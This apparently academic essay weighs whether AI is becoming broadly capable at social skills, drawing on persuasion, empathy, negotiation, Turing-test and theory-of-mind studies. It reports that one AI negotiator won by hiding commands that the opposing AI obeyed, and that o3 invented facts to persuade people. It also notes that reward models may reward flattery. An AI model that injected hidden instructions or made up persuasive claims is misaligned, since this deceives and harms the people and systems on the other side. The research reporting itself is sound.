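Language models can learn some new tasks from a few examples, which is the best reply to Chollet and to Mitchell, who wrote that deep-learning systems often could not transfer what they had learned to new situations. GPT-3 could already translate words into French after seeing a few examples, which Chollet's lookup table couldn't have done.

How much this shows depends on what counts as new. GPT-3 was trained on plenty of French, so the examples may only have indicated which of its existing skills to use. In Chollet's terms, the model needed little experience because it had large priors. The reply is stronger for tasks that don't closely resemble anything in the training data, which the ARC puzzles were meant to provide. AI systems have now solved nearly all of the first set, though developers had years to prepare for them.

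Another reply is that narrow success at language differs from narrow success at games. Chollet argued that any fixed goal encourages shortcuts, and in chess one shortcut, fast search, was enough for the whole game. Predicting text is also a fixed goal, but a shortcut that works for condolences is little help with tax law or a quarrel between neighbours. A network that predicts all three well needs either a great many shortcuts or something more general. This makes a more general ability more plausible than it was for chess, but doesn't rule out a large collection of shortcuts.

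Machines can now carry on a conversation in writing, so Mitchell has lost the best example for her point that some things people do without much thought are the hardest for machines. Her example of charades came from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had noted that the game takes acting, language and theory of mind. Mitchell thought these were far beyond anything AI could do. That is no longer true of language, and whether AI has theory of mind is disputed. Acting out a film title is still a different skill from producing text.

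Other objections are as strong as they were. Early success is poor evidence of later success when nobody knows what lies between, and calling a kind letter "empathy" overstates what the letter can show. Separating ability from training data has probably become harder, since outsiders don't know what the largest models were trained on. The objection about bodies and emotions is hard to assess, but some AI builders take part of it seriously. Sutskever worries that models may lack what emotions give people, which is close to Mitchell's concern.

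Two well-known critics have not changed their minds. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that a system needs to learn how the physical world works, and that it can't learn this from text alone. In September 2026, Marcus disputed that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, amounted to AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). Both statements concern the final goal and leave open how far language models will get. A model might do most written office work and still fall well short of what LeCun means by human-level intelligence.

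### Progress where answers are easy to check

Some researchers think AI is becoming broad but will stay uneven, because it improves fastest where developers have a good signal to train on. Andrej Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a task was whether someone could specify it as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, he writes, the best predictor is now whether a program can verify the result.

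Karpathy argues that a system improves by practising, which requires it to be able to start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one. Mathematics and programming meet all three requirements. For tasks that don't, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skill carries over from other tasks. Karpathy expects these tasks to lag, especially those that combine knowledge of the real world, context and common sense.

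Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, notes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and only moments to check. Checking every fact in an essay, however, can take longer than writing it. The blogger NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, summarises Wei's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei gives five conditions for easy verification: there is an objective right answer, each check takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the result ranks answers from better to worse.

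The phone company could try to check the size of the refund, whether a reward model gives the reply a high score, and whether the daughter still trusts the company a year later.

| Condition | Size of refund | Reward model's score | Trust a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective answer | Yes | No, people's tastes differ | Partly, since she stays or leaves |
| Quick to check | Yes | Yes | No |
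| Many answers at once | Yes | Yes | No, she gets only one reply |
| Tracks real quality | Yes | Partly, since flattery may score well | Partly, since prices matter too |
| Ranks answers | Only as right or wrong | Yes | Roughly |

A reward model can score any number of replies quickly and inexpensively, so developers can train on its scores heavily, but the scores track quality imperfectly. AI will therefore probably improve quickly at soft skills that win approval, even though these have no checkable answers, and more slowly at what does people good over time. Karpathy's list of verifiable tasks includes the amount of time people spend watching videos, which is easy to measure. A system could get very good at increasing that time without benefiting the viewers.

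Soft skills also differ in how easily AI can practise them and how easily the results can be judged. Two AI systems can bargain over the price of a used car thousands of times in an afternoon, and a program can score each deal. Persuasion is harder to practise, but researchers can at least ask people whether they changed their minds. No one can go back and try a different apology to a grieving daughter, and a team may take years to find out whether it had a good leader. On this view, AI should get good at bargaining before leading. But practice against other machines may teach a system tricks that work only on machines.

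One weakness of the verifiability argument is that it explains recent progress better than it explains how language models became broad in the first place. Karpathy calls imitation a weaker means of training, but imitation gave chatbots their fluent conversation and some ability in almost everything else people write about. Prediction was always checkable in a sense, since the training text contains the next token, but the check only measures resemblance to human writing.

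The other weakness is that developers choose what to train on. According to xskill's summary of a later interview, Karpathy added that a model's strengths also depend on how much attention AI labs give a task. This is surely right, but it makes the theory harder to test. If AI does badly at some easily checked task, a supporter can say the labs neglected it. A fair test would compare tasks that had received similar effort.

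Whether ability looks uneven also depends on the standard, which here is human ability. Chollet points out that people are specialised too. They are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. To a species good at both, human ability would look uneven. In practice, AI's gaps matter if they affect the work people want done.

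### Many services instead of one general agent

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that AI could become good at most things without the single, all-purpose system people usually imagine. It describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform some task, others coordinate them, and still others develop new services as people ask for them. Together, these systems could cover nearly any task, even if no single one could. In a talk published as Effective Altruism's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose in his term as "general" does in AGI.

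At the phone company, one service might read the daughter's letter, another find the account, a third work out the refund and a fourth write the reply. If the company started selling insurance, a development service would build what the company needed to handle claims. The company's AI would seem to customers able to deal with anything, but the service that wrote to the daughter might be unable to handle insurance at all.

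Drexler also separates knowing a lot from being able to do a lot. A translation system might need to know about psychology, history and chemistry to translate well, but it would still only translate. He also separates learning from competence. As with AlphaZero, a fully general learning method makes it possible to learn any skill but doesn't guarantee that a given system has learned it.

This makes Chollet's argument less important in practice. If a laboratory can keep producing new systems, it may not matter much that each one learns inefficiently or can't learn at all once it is in use. A call centre worker who loses her job is affected in much the same way whether she is replaced by one general system or 40 specialised ones.

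Part of Drexler's account looks dated, because he wrote before GPT-3 and a single language model can now translate, do arithmetic and write an apology. But he allowed for broad services as well as narrow ones, and a language model that a company connects to its billing program and tests on complaints from its own customers is close to what he described.

Coordination is a more serious difficulty. A service that writes an apology without access to the billing service's findings may apologise for the wrong thing. A coordinating service could pass on the findings, but it would have to understand the bill, the death and the daughter's state of mind well enough to select what mattered. The more of this it did, the more it would resemble the general agent that the model was supposed to make unnecessary. Dealing with people may be especially hard to divide among services, because almost any fact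 about a person can affect what one should say to them.

### Where the predictions differ

Mitchell and Chollet would often expect the same results as Karpathy and Wei, such as AI writing good condolences before it could run a complaints department. The two pairs differ over what would happen if someone found a quick and reliable way to check AI's work on a task it does badly. Suppose a company could measure whether a quarrel between two colleagues was really over. Karpathy and Wei's argument implies that AI would soon become good at settling quarrels, whereas Chollet's implies that it would score well on quarrels like those in its training but fail when the colleagues were fighting about something new.

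Optimists expect scores on different kinds of test to rise together. If the verifiability argument is right, scores in mathematics and programming will instead rise faster than scores on tasks that depend on judgement, and the gap will widen as developers train more on checkable answers. Sceptics in Chollet's style can accept either pattern, because developers may have trained for all the tests. Unlike the others, they predict that scores will drop sharply on tasks that neither the model nor its developers could have prepared for.

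The views differ more clearly on transfer. If practice at mathematics made models much better at settling quarrels, it would hardly matter that success there is hard to check, because models would gain the skill anyway. The view that AI will stay uneven therefore depends on transfer being weak, at least between checkable tasks and social ones. Strong transfer would count against both that view and Chollet's 2019 judgement of deep learning.

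Drexler's model predicts that AI will take on more and more kinds of work even where individual systems stay limited, because developers will build or adapt a system for each. It makes no firm prediction about transfer or about how scores correlate within one system. It would look less useful if organisations found that one unmodified AI system could do each new job as well as a tailored one.

For soft skills, the verifiability argument predicts that people's immediate ratings of AI will improve faster than the lasting results, and that the gap will be widest where results take longest to appear. People who expect narrow ability to broaden have no special reason to predict that gap. If it failed to appear, that would seriously weaken the verifiability argument and strengthen the case that imitation brings real social skill.

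## How AI compares with people in short written encounters

Chatbots' poor record at passing for human, which Frey and Osborne relied on in 2013, is now out of date. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges hold two typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program. After five minutes, the judges said which they thought was the person. The participants, 126 students and 158 people recruited online, completed 1,023 rounds. When the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a character to play, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

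### Playing a part

The character was a rather introverted 19-year-old who liked video games. Jones and Bergen told the model to write mostly in replies of fewer than five words, with some slang and no full stops at the end, and not to pretend to know much. They also told it not to try very hard to seem human. They had chosen this character after a pilot with five sets of instructions and seven models.

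GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the character but only 36% without it, a drop of 37 percentage points. In the version without the character, the researchers still told the model that it was taking a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the judge, and they gave it the rules and some recent news. Meta's Llama 3.1 also did worse without the character, falling from 56% to 38%. The researchers tested the older GPT-4o only without the character, and it won 21%. That was no better than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules and won 23%. The gap between GPT-4.5's 73% and GPT-4o's 21% therefore reflects a difference between the models as well as the effect of the character.

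GPT-4.5 could evidently already write like a bored teenager. But when given only the goal, it usually did not identify that style as a good way to reach it, so the researchers had to supply the idea.

Jones and Bergen consider this "a distinction without a difference". They point out that developers could train a model to behave this way by default, and that a model is flexible largely because it takes on roles so easily. They are surely right in the case of a phone company, where someone can write the instructions once and use them for every customer. But deciding how to come across is a large part of social skill in people, and on this evidence GPT-4.5 was much better at carrying out such a decision than at making one.

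The test was also more social than Turing seems to have expected. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in half of them, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some took ignorance as a sign of being human, and they were often right. Others judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Passing therefore shows that a system can seem like an ordinary person for five minutes. Many ordinary people would answer the bereaved daughter's letter badly, so passing doesn't show that a system could answer it well.

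### Emotional intelligence on paper

Psychologists often measure emotional intelligence with short scenes and a choice of answers. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, ten times each. The models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, averaged 81%, while people in the tests' original validation studies averaged 56%.

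That human average is fairly easy to beat. It comes from older samples, several made up largely of undergraduates. When Schlegel and her colleagues gave the original tests, two in short form, to 467 people recruited online, the average was 62%.

The comparison is also least fair where the models' lead is largest. Two of the tests, about handling one's own emotions and other people's at work, ask people to choose what they would think or do. The models led by 30 points on each of these, against 18 to 26 points on the other three. In the test about one's own emotions, each question offers two helpful thoughts and two unhelpful ones, and the test-taker picks two. Picking at random would earn 50% on average, and people scored 56% in the older sample and 54% in the newer one. Adults surely know more than that about which thoughts help. Many probably lost marks by admitting that they would brood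 or decide that the boss was always unfair, whereas a model can pick the answers a psychologist would recommend.

The models may also have seen the questions before, since complete lists of items for three of the tests are available online. This can't easily explain the whole result, because the models still scored 86% on the test about one's own emotions. Copyright prevents publication of that test's items, although copyrighted material sometimes leaks.

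Schlegel's team also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. Overall, people found the new versions about as hard as the originals, and raters judged that 88% of the new scenes did not closely resemble any original scene. Quality varied a good deal between tests. On one, people scored 69% on the original and 93% on ChatGPT's version, which was much too easy. Still, a model that had only memorised an answer key could not have written usable new questions.

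These results are good evidence that models from 2024 had absorbed much of what psychologists know about emotions. They are weaker evidence that the models could deal well with people. Someone answering a bereaved customer's letter has to write a reply rather than choose from five, one of which an expert has marked as correct. A person can also know what to say in a test and still say the wrong thing to a colleague in tears.

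### Feeling empathy and showing it

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, measured how people do without a list of answers to choose from. They asked 968 Americans to comfort a chatbot playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or whose parent had just died. Each participant had three typed conversations of about four minutes. GPT-4o then scored their messages, giving credit for encouraging the other person to say more, acknowledging their feelings and showing understanding, and taking marks off for giving unwanted advice, turning the conversation to oneself and brushing feelings aside.

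People's ratings of their own empathy barely predicted how well they did. Their answers to two standard questionnaires accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in scores, and their answers about the conversation they had just finished accounted for at most 2.7%. Of the participants, 87% thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while GPT-4o rated 9% as having done so effectively. Many participants presumably did feel for the person and then told them what to do. About a fifth of all messages contained advice, dismissals or talk about oneself of the kind that guides to empathy recommend avoiding.

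GPT-4o both played the person in trouble and scored the replies, so the scores could reflect biases specific to that model. To check this, the researchers had 150 people compare pairs of conversations and say which would make someone feel more heard. The raters agreed with GPT-4o no more often than chance when its scores differed by one point, 73% of the time when they differed by five, and 93% when they differed by ten. This is reassuring about large differences in score, but the raters had not taken part in the conversations, and the loss of a parent was simulated.

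Feedback from an AI coach between conversations raised people's scores by about one standard deviation. A few minutes of coaching probably didn't make them care more. They had learned a technique, which a machine could learn too. This weakens the common argument against AI that a system with no feelings can't express concern well. Caring may still matter a great deal in other ways, for example by affecting whether someone writes to the bereaved at all.

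Readers often prefer replies written by AI. Kumar and colleagues cite several comparisons in which people rated language models' replies as more empathic than the average person's when they didn't know who had written them, although learning that the author is an AI affects the ratings. In Kumar and colleagues' own simulations, four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, also scored highly at comforting.

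Those models sounded much more alike than people did. The researchers measured how much each message differed in meaning from the most similar message in another conversation, with 0 meaning no difference. The models averaged between 0.18 and 0.20, while randomly chosen human conversations averaged 0.44. The best tenth of human conversations averaged at least 0.35, so people who comforted well were somewhat more alike than people in general. A customer reading one reply couldn't notice the models' similarity, but bereaved families in a small town might eventually notice if a phone company sent them all the same message.

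### Changing people's minds

Ratings of empathy measure expression. Persuasion studies give better evidence of the effect on people, because researchers can measure whether anyone changed their mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

Three of the experiments were about politics. Each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of persuader they had. Conversations typically lasted about 15 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders were leading models of 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Opus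 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

On average, AI moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did. Human persuaders had between a third and two thirds of that effect.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Shift over control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 from a British fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
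| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and were competing for a top prize of £1,000. Even so, when Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the ability of every human persuader in the first two experiments, none scored above the average for AI. AI was also better at winning over opponents. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

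The researchers then brought back 43 debaters for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could easily have been chance. In an analysis that estimated AI's effect separately for each experiment, its lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

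### Speed and volume

In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. So the researchers made one version of the AI wait about as long as a debater would and write messages of about the same length. This finally eliminated its lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of zero (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better).

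The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and the people they were trying to persuade seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false.

Much of AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can deliver. This is a formidable ability, but it isn't obviously a soft skill. The bereaved daughter would find little comfort in 37 facts about billing, and a colleague who answered every disagreement with three dozen facts would not be considered tactful. He might not even need to work out what the other person was thinking. Whether AI can do that is a separate question.

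AI was more persuasive than persuasive people were, but partly because it used a method that people can't. Its success is therefore weaker evidence of how well AI imitates them than it first seems.

When slowed to human speed, the AI matched the coached debaters, who had moved people 9.7 points further than the control conversation. Random laypeople in the earlier experiment managed 4.7 points. Comparisons across experiments are rough, but the slowed AI was probably about twice as persuasive as an ordinary person typing at the same pace.

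Facts don't explain everything either. The reported gains from coaching imply that the coached debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made more than twice as many. The extra facts may have done little good, or the debaters may have made up the difference in some other way. We can't tell from this experiment, because slowing the AI also changed the length of its messages and the number of its claims.

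In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. So if the debaters did have another method, it wasn't simply relying less on facts. This result may apply only to strangers typing about public policy, where facts are unusually relevant and there is little time for warmth to have an effect. The chat program may also have limited people, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied.

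### Money and time

Participants give up nothing by changing a rating on a scale, so the fourth experiment used money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted by text with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about an unrelated subject. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

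The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control conversation, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The total AI collected was not three times as large, because people also gave something after the control conversation, which was on an unrelated topic. AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and its donors gave larger amounts. People also rated AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to.

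The experiment didn't include a slowed-down AI, so we don't know how much of the advantage came from volume. The researchers also told the model to explain what a donation achieves, an approach that earlier work had shown to be effective. In the political experiments too, they gave AI a strategy that previous research had found to work best. As with the teenage character in the Turing test, people had made an important social decision for the AI before the conversation began. The canvassers presumably do most of their usual work aloud, and giving away part of a £1 windfall is a much smaller commitment than signing up for a monthly payment.

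In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants. Among those who answered again about politics, five to ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

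If the verifiability argument is right, AI's advantage should be smaller in lasting results than in immediate reactions. The political results partly fit this, since AI's lead over people fell from 5.6 points to 1.5. But human persuasion faded at least as fast. AI kept 14% of its original effect and people kept 5%, so there is no sign here that AI's persuasion was shallower than people's. Mostly, the results show that a single conversation with a stranger, human or AI, has little long-term effect.

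### Striking a deal

Negotiators, unlike persuaders, usually have to give something up to reach agreement, and they must also judge when to stop asking for more. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, organised a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The negotiators all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and faced one another about 120,000 times, haggling over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The researchers then had another model score each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs.

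Warm negotiators left the other side more satisfied and reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides can gain by giving way on different issues, they also earned more overall. Yet among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm negotiators earned less than cold ones. These results can both be true because warm negotiators reached more deals. In an invented example, a warm negotiator that reaches a deal 80% of the time and earns 50 points per deal averages 40 points per negotiation, while a cold one that reaches a deal 60% of the time and earns 60 points per deal averages 36.

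Language models learned from human correspondence, in which kind words and agreement often go together, so one model might well respond to another's warmth by agreeing more readily. It is less certain whether people would react the same way. A smaller part of the competition, in which AI negotiated with people, was still under way. Its early results showed a moderate correlation between the satisfaction ratings given by people and by AI. Nobody assigned warmth at random, so the people who wrote friendly instructions may have written better ones in other respects.

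The AI negotiator that claimed the most for itself used a different method. It hid commands in its messages, and the opposing AI mistook them for its own instructions and gave away its bargaining position. The same messages would only have puzzled a human opponent. The negotiator ranked in the bottom 4% for opponents' satisfaction.

The best all-round negotiator prepared thoroughly before the talks started, working through its own priorities, when to walk away, and what the other side probably wanted. A person had written this preparation into its instructions, and it is much what a good negotiation course would teach. The negotiator reached a deal 81% of the time, and its opponents were among the most satisfied in the competition.

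In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared how people bargain with how AI bargains when given little guidance of that sort. They recruited 216 people to trade coloured chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. The value of each other colour varied by player, from 10 cents to a dollar, and players knew only their own values. If blue chips were worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, both could gain from a trade. The players took turns to propose trades, nine in all, and kept the money they made. The researchers then had groups of AI players play the same games from the same starting positions.

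The researchers compared each group's total gain with the largest gain that someone who knew all the values in advance could have arranged without leaving anyone worse off. In the three-colour version, people achieved 59% of that maximum and GPT-4o achieved 62%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved only 42% to 45% across the versions of the game. Judged only by total gain, GPT-4o looked like an adequate substitute for a person.

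GPT-4o reached its result by trading differently from people. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, even though they were playing with strangers and had no reputation to protect. Many said afterwards that they had wanted to be fair. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it requested, sometimes several for one, and the other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. This kept the trading going, but players gave up chips early and then lacked them when a better offer came. More elaborate instructions did not improve the results much.

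A program that the researchers had written for this one game earned the highest totals, between 74% and 80% of the maximum. It estimated what the chips were worth to the other players, revised its estimates whenever they accepted or refused an offer, and proposed the trade it expected to gain the most from. The other players often refused its offers. It still outscored both the people and the language models, even though it could not have written a message of condolence.

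The chip game involved no conversation, so it tested only the bargaining part of negotiation. The models in it date from 2024. Its most important limit is that people and AI never played each other. GPT-4o's generosity did it little harm when every other player was equally generous. It would probably have done much worse against someone who noticed that it would hand over several chips for one.

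## Whether AI models other people's minds, and whether it needs to

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, want and intend. An AI that persuades people by producing facts quickly, as in the contest with the debaters, may not need much of it. Psychologists studied this ability in children long before anyone tested chatbots for it, and their standard test is a short story about someone who is mistaken.

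### Sally's marble

In a false-belief test, a child has to keep another person's belief apart from the facts. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced this kind of test in 1983, and Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues added Sally and Anne two years later. In their version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The child then says where Sally will look for the marble. Very young children tend to name the box, where the marble is. From about the age of four, children increasingly name the basket, where Sally believes it is.

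The psychologist Michal Kosinski found that OpenAI's GPT models solved such tests about as often as young children do. He argued that the ability had emerged from learning to predict text, according to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026). Sutskever's argument, applied to this skill, is that a network predicts stories better if it keeps track of who saw what. But the Sally-Anne test is among the best known in psychology, so the training text contains many copies of it with the answer. A model could have learned that when a story has two containers and somebody leaves the room, the answer is the first container.

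In 2023 the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman tried to tell these explanations apart by making small changes to the stories. In one standard test, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and a character who has read only the label expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn, but the model he tested still answered that the character would expect chocolate. He concluded that models were using shortcuts.

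Jones and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, later altered the stories one step at a time and found a more specific cause. Models often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. A model might therefore reason fairly well about beliefs but know too little about transparent bags to work out what a person can see. This weakens Ullman's conclusion, although a customer would still get the wrong answer.

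Later models scored higher on theory of mind tests. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Siy, Keeling and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 performed at about adult level on nested questions of the form "I think that you believe that she knows". *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models that reason at length before answering are close to perfect on stories in which a character is sarcastic or bluffing, but it warns that good Sally-Anne scores may reflect how well known the test is. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) observed that the growing number of tests has not brought agreement.

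### Knowing, predicting and planning

A model can also identify a belief correctly and then fail to use it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses short stories with separate questions about what a person knows and what the person will do. In such a story, a shopper might pick up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. The questions would be whether she knows the milk is sour and whether she will pay for it or complain.

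Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) gave these questions to three small open models in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. Llama-3.1-8B correctly judged what a person knew in 99.4% of cases, but correctly predicted what the person would do in only 28.9%. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%, so the model usually predicted that people would act on facts it could tell they didn't have. Reminding it of what the person knew raised its prediction score to 63.2%, so it evidently had much of the ability but didn't use it unprompted.

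Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough to predict where Sally will look, without considering her beliefs. Persuading someone takes more than predicting their behaviour, because a persuader has to know what would change the other person's beliefs, and often has to find out first what those beliefs are. Moore and colleagues call this ability planning theory of mind.

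Suppose the bereaved daughter keeps putting off closing her father's account because closing it would delete his voicemail greeting, the only recording she has of his voice. An onlooker could predict that another bill would upset her. But to settle the matter well, the chatbot would have to learn about the greeting by asking her, because knowing how bereaved customers usually behave wouldn't reveal it.

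### A game of selective disclosure

Moore and colleagues built a game in which asking questions matters. A persuader and a target exchange typed messages about three proposals, such as changes to a school's lunch menu. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged three things, which in the lunch example are the school's budget, students' choice and animal welfare. The persuader wants one proposal to win and knows all nine effects, of which the target knows only five.

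In a simple example, the persuader wants proposal A, and the target likes all three things. The target counts a rise in any of them as 1, a fall as −1 and an unknown effect as 0.

| Proposal | What the target sees at first | After two chosen facts | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The target starts out preferring C. If the persuader reveals everything, B wins, because it has two hidden benefits. For A to win, the persuader has to reveal A's hidden benefit and C's hidden cost, and say nothing about B. Revealing only A's benefit ties A with C, and the target that Moore and colleagues programmed keeps its earlier choice in a tie. Which facts to reveal also depends on what the target likes. If A's hidden effect is more choice for students and the target dislikes choice, mentioning it would hurt A.

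Luck is not much help. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two spoil the result and five make no difference. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, with repeats allowed, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of never revealing a spoiling fact. The part in brackets is the chance that, in that case, both needed facts come up. The result peaks at about 7.5%, with six facts.

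Every experiment had a "shown" version, in which the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and a "hidden" version, in which the persuader had to find this out. The AI persuader was always o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

### Three kinds of target

In the first experiment, the target was a program. It answered questions truthfully, gave no information unless asked, and always chose the best proposal given the information it had, so flattery and rhetoric had no effect on it. o3 played 200 games, and 124 people recruited online played 401 games.

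In the second, people took the program's place. Moore and colleagues gave them a set of values to act on and paid them a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fitted those values. In the third, targets acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a survey. A persuader could now also win by changing what the target cared about.

| Target | Persuader | Success, hidden | Success, shown |
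|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| Person with own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| Person with own values | People | 37% | 54% |

When playing against the program, o3 was much better than people at working out which facts to reveal if it could see the program's values, but it did no better than chance if it couldn't. It asked fewer questions than people did (an average of 4.7 per game, compared with 6.1) and revealed more pieces of information (5.3, compared with 2.5). In one published game, o3 opened by saying its proposal would speed up AI development and raise public trust in AI. It made the same case twice more before checking whether the program wanted either, and the program disliked both. In another game, a successful human player began by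 asking what the program was choosing and what it liked and disliked.

Against people, this weakness barely showed in the results. In the hidden version with assigned values, o3 asked about what the target knew or wanted only 0.4 times per game, yet it won half its games. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only in the shown version, both in this experiment and in the one that used people's own values.

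The samples in the experiments with human targets were small. Moore and colleagues dropped many games in which the target's first choice didn't fit the target's supposed values. This left 184 of the 413 games in which targets were assigned values, and 146 of the 422 in which they used their own. The 94% in the table is 17 of 18 games. There is good evidence that o3 can persuade people without asking them much, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

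### How it won without asking

Moore and colleagues worked out what the program would have chosen if it had received the same information as the human targets. In the hidden version with assigned values, o3 persuaded human targets in 51% of games, but the information it gave them would have persuaded the program in 2%. For human persuaders, the figures were 34% with human targets and 2% with the program. So human persuaders, like o3, mostly succeeded by some means other than choosing exactly the right facts.

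Part of the explanation is that human targets were more obliging than the program. They volunteered what they wanted, so persuaders had less need to ask. They could also give way in a tie, which the program never did. They weren't gullible, because with assigned values their choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been, and in 19% of games they were better.

o3 also supplied details that nobody had given it. The game specified only whether a proposal would raise or lower something. In one published conversation about ocean energy, o3 told the target that 2% of project revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral, and that the turbines' frames would act as artificial reefs. The target asked several more questions and then chose o3's proposal. A persuader who can invent a good answer to any objection has less need to know in advance what the objections will be.

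Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive moves, whereas people can also reason about what causes a belief. They acknowledge that o3 may instead be poor at planning over several steps, or unprepared for a partner who volunteers nothing, since most written conversations are cooperative. People also did poorly. They lost 71% of their games against the program when the target's values were hidden, and did slightly worse when they could see those values, which suggests that they struggled to work out which facts to reveal. o3 could do that but was bad at finding out what it needed to know.

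### What newer models can do

Newer models are better at using information about other minds when they have it, but whether they are better at getting it is much less clear. None of the 2026 follow-ups repeats Moore's game, so they provide only indirect evidence about o3's failure.

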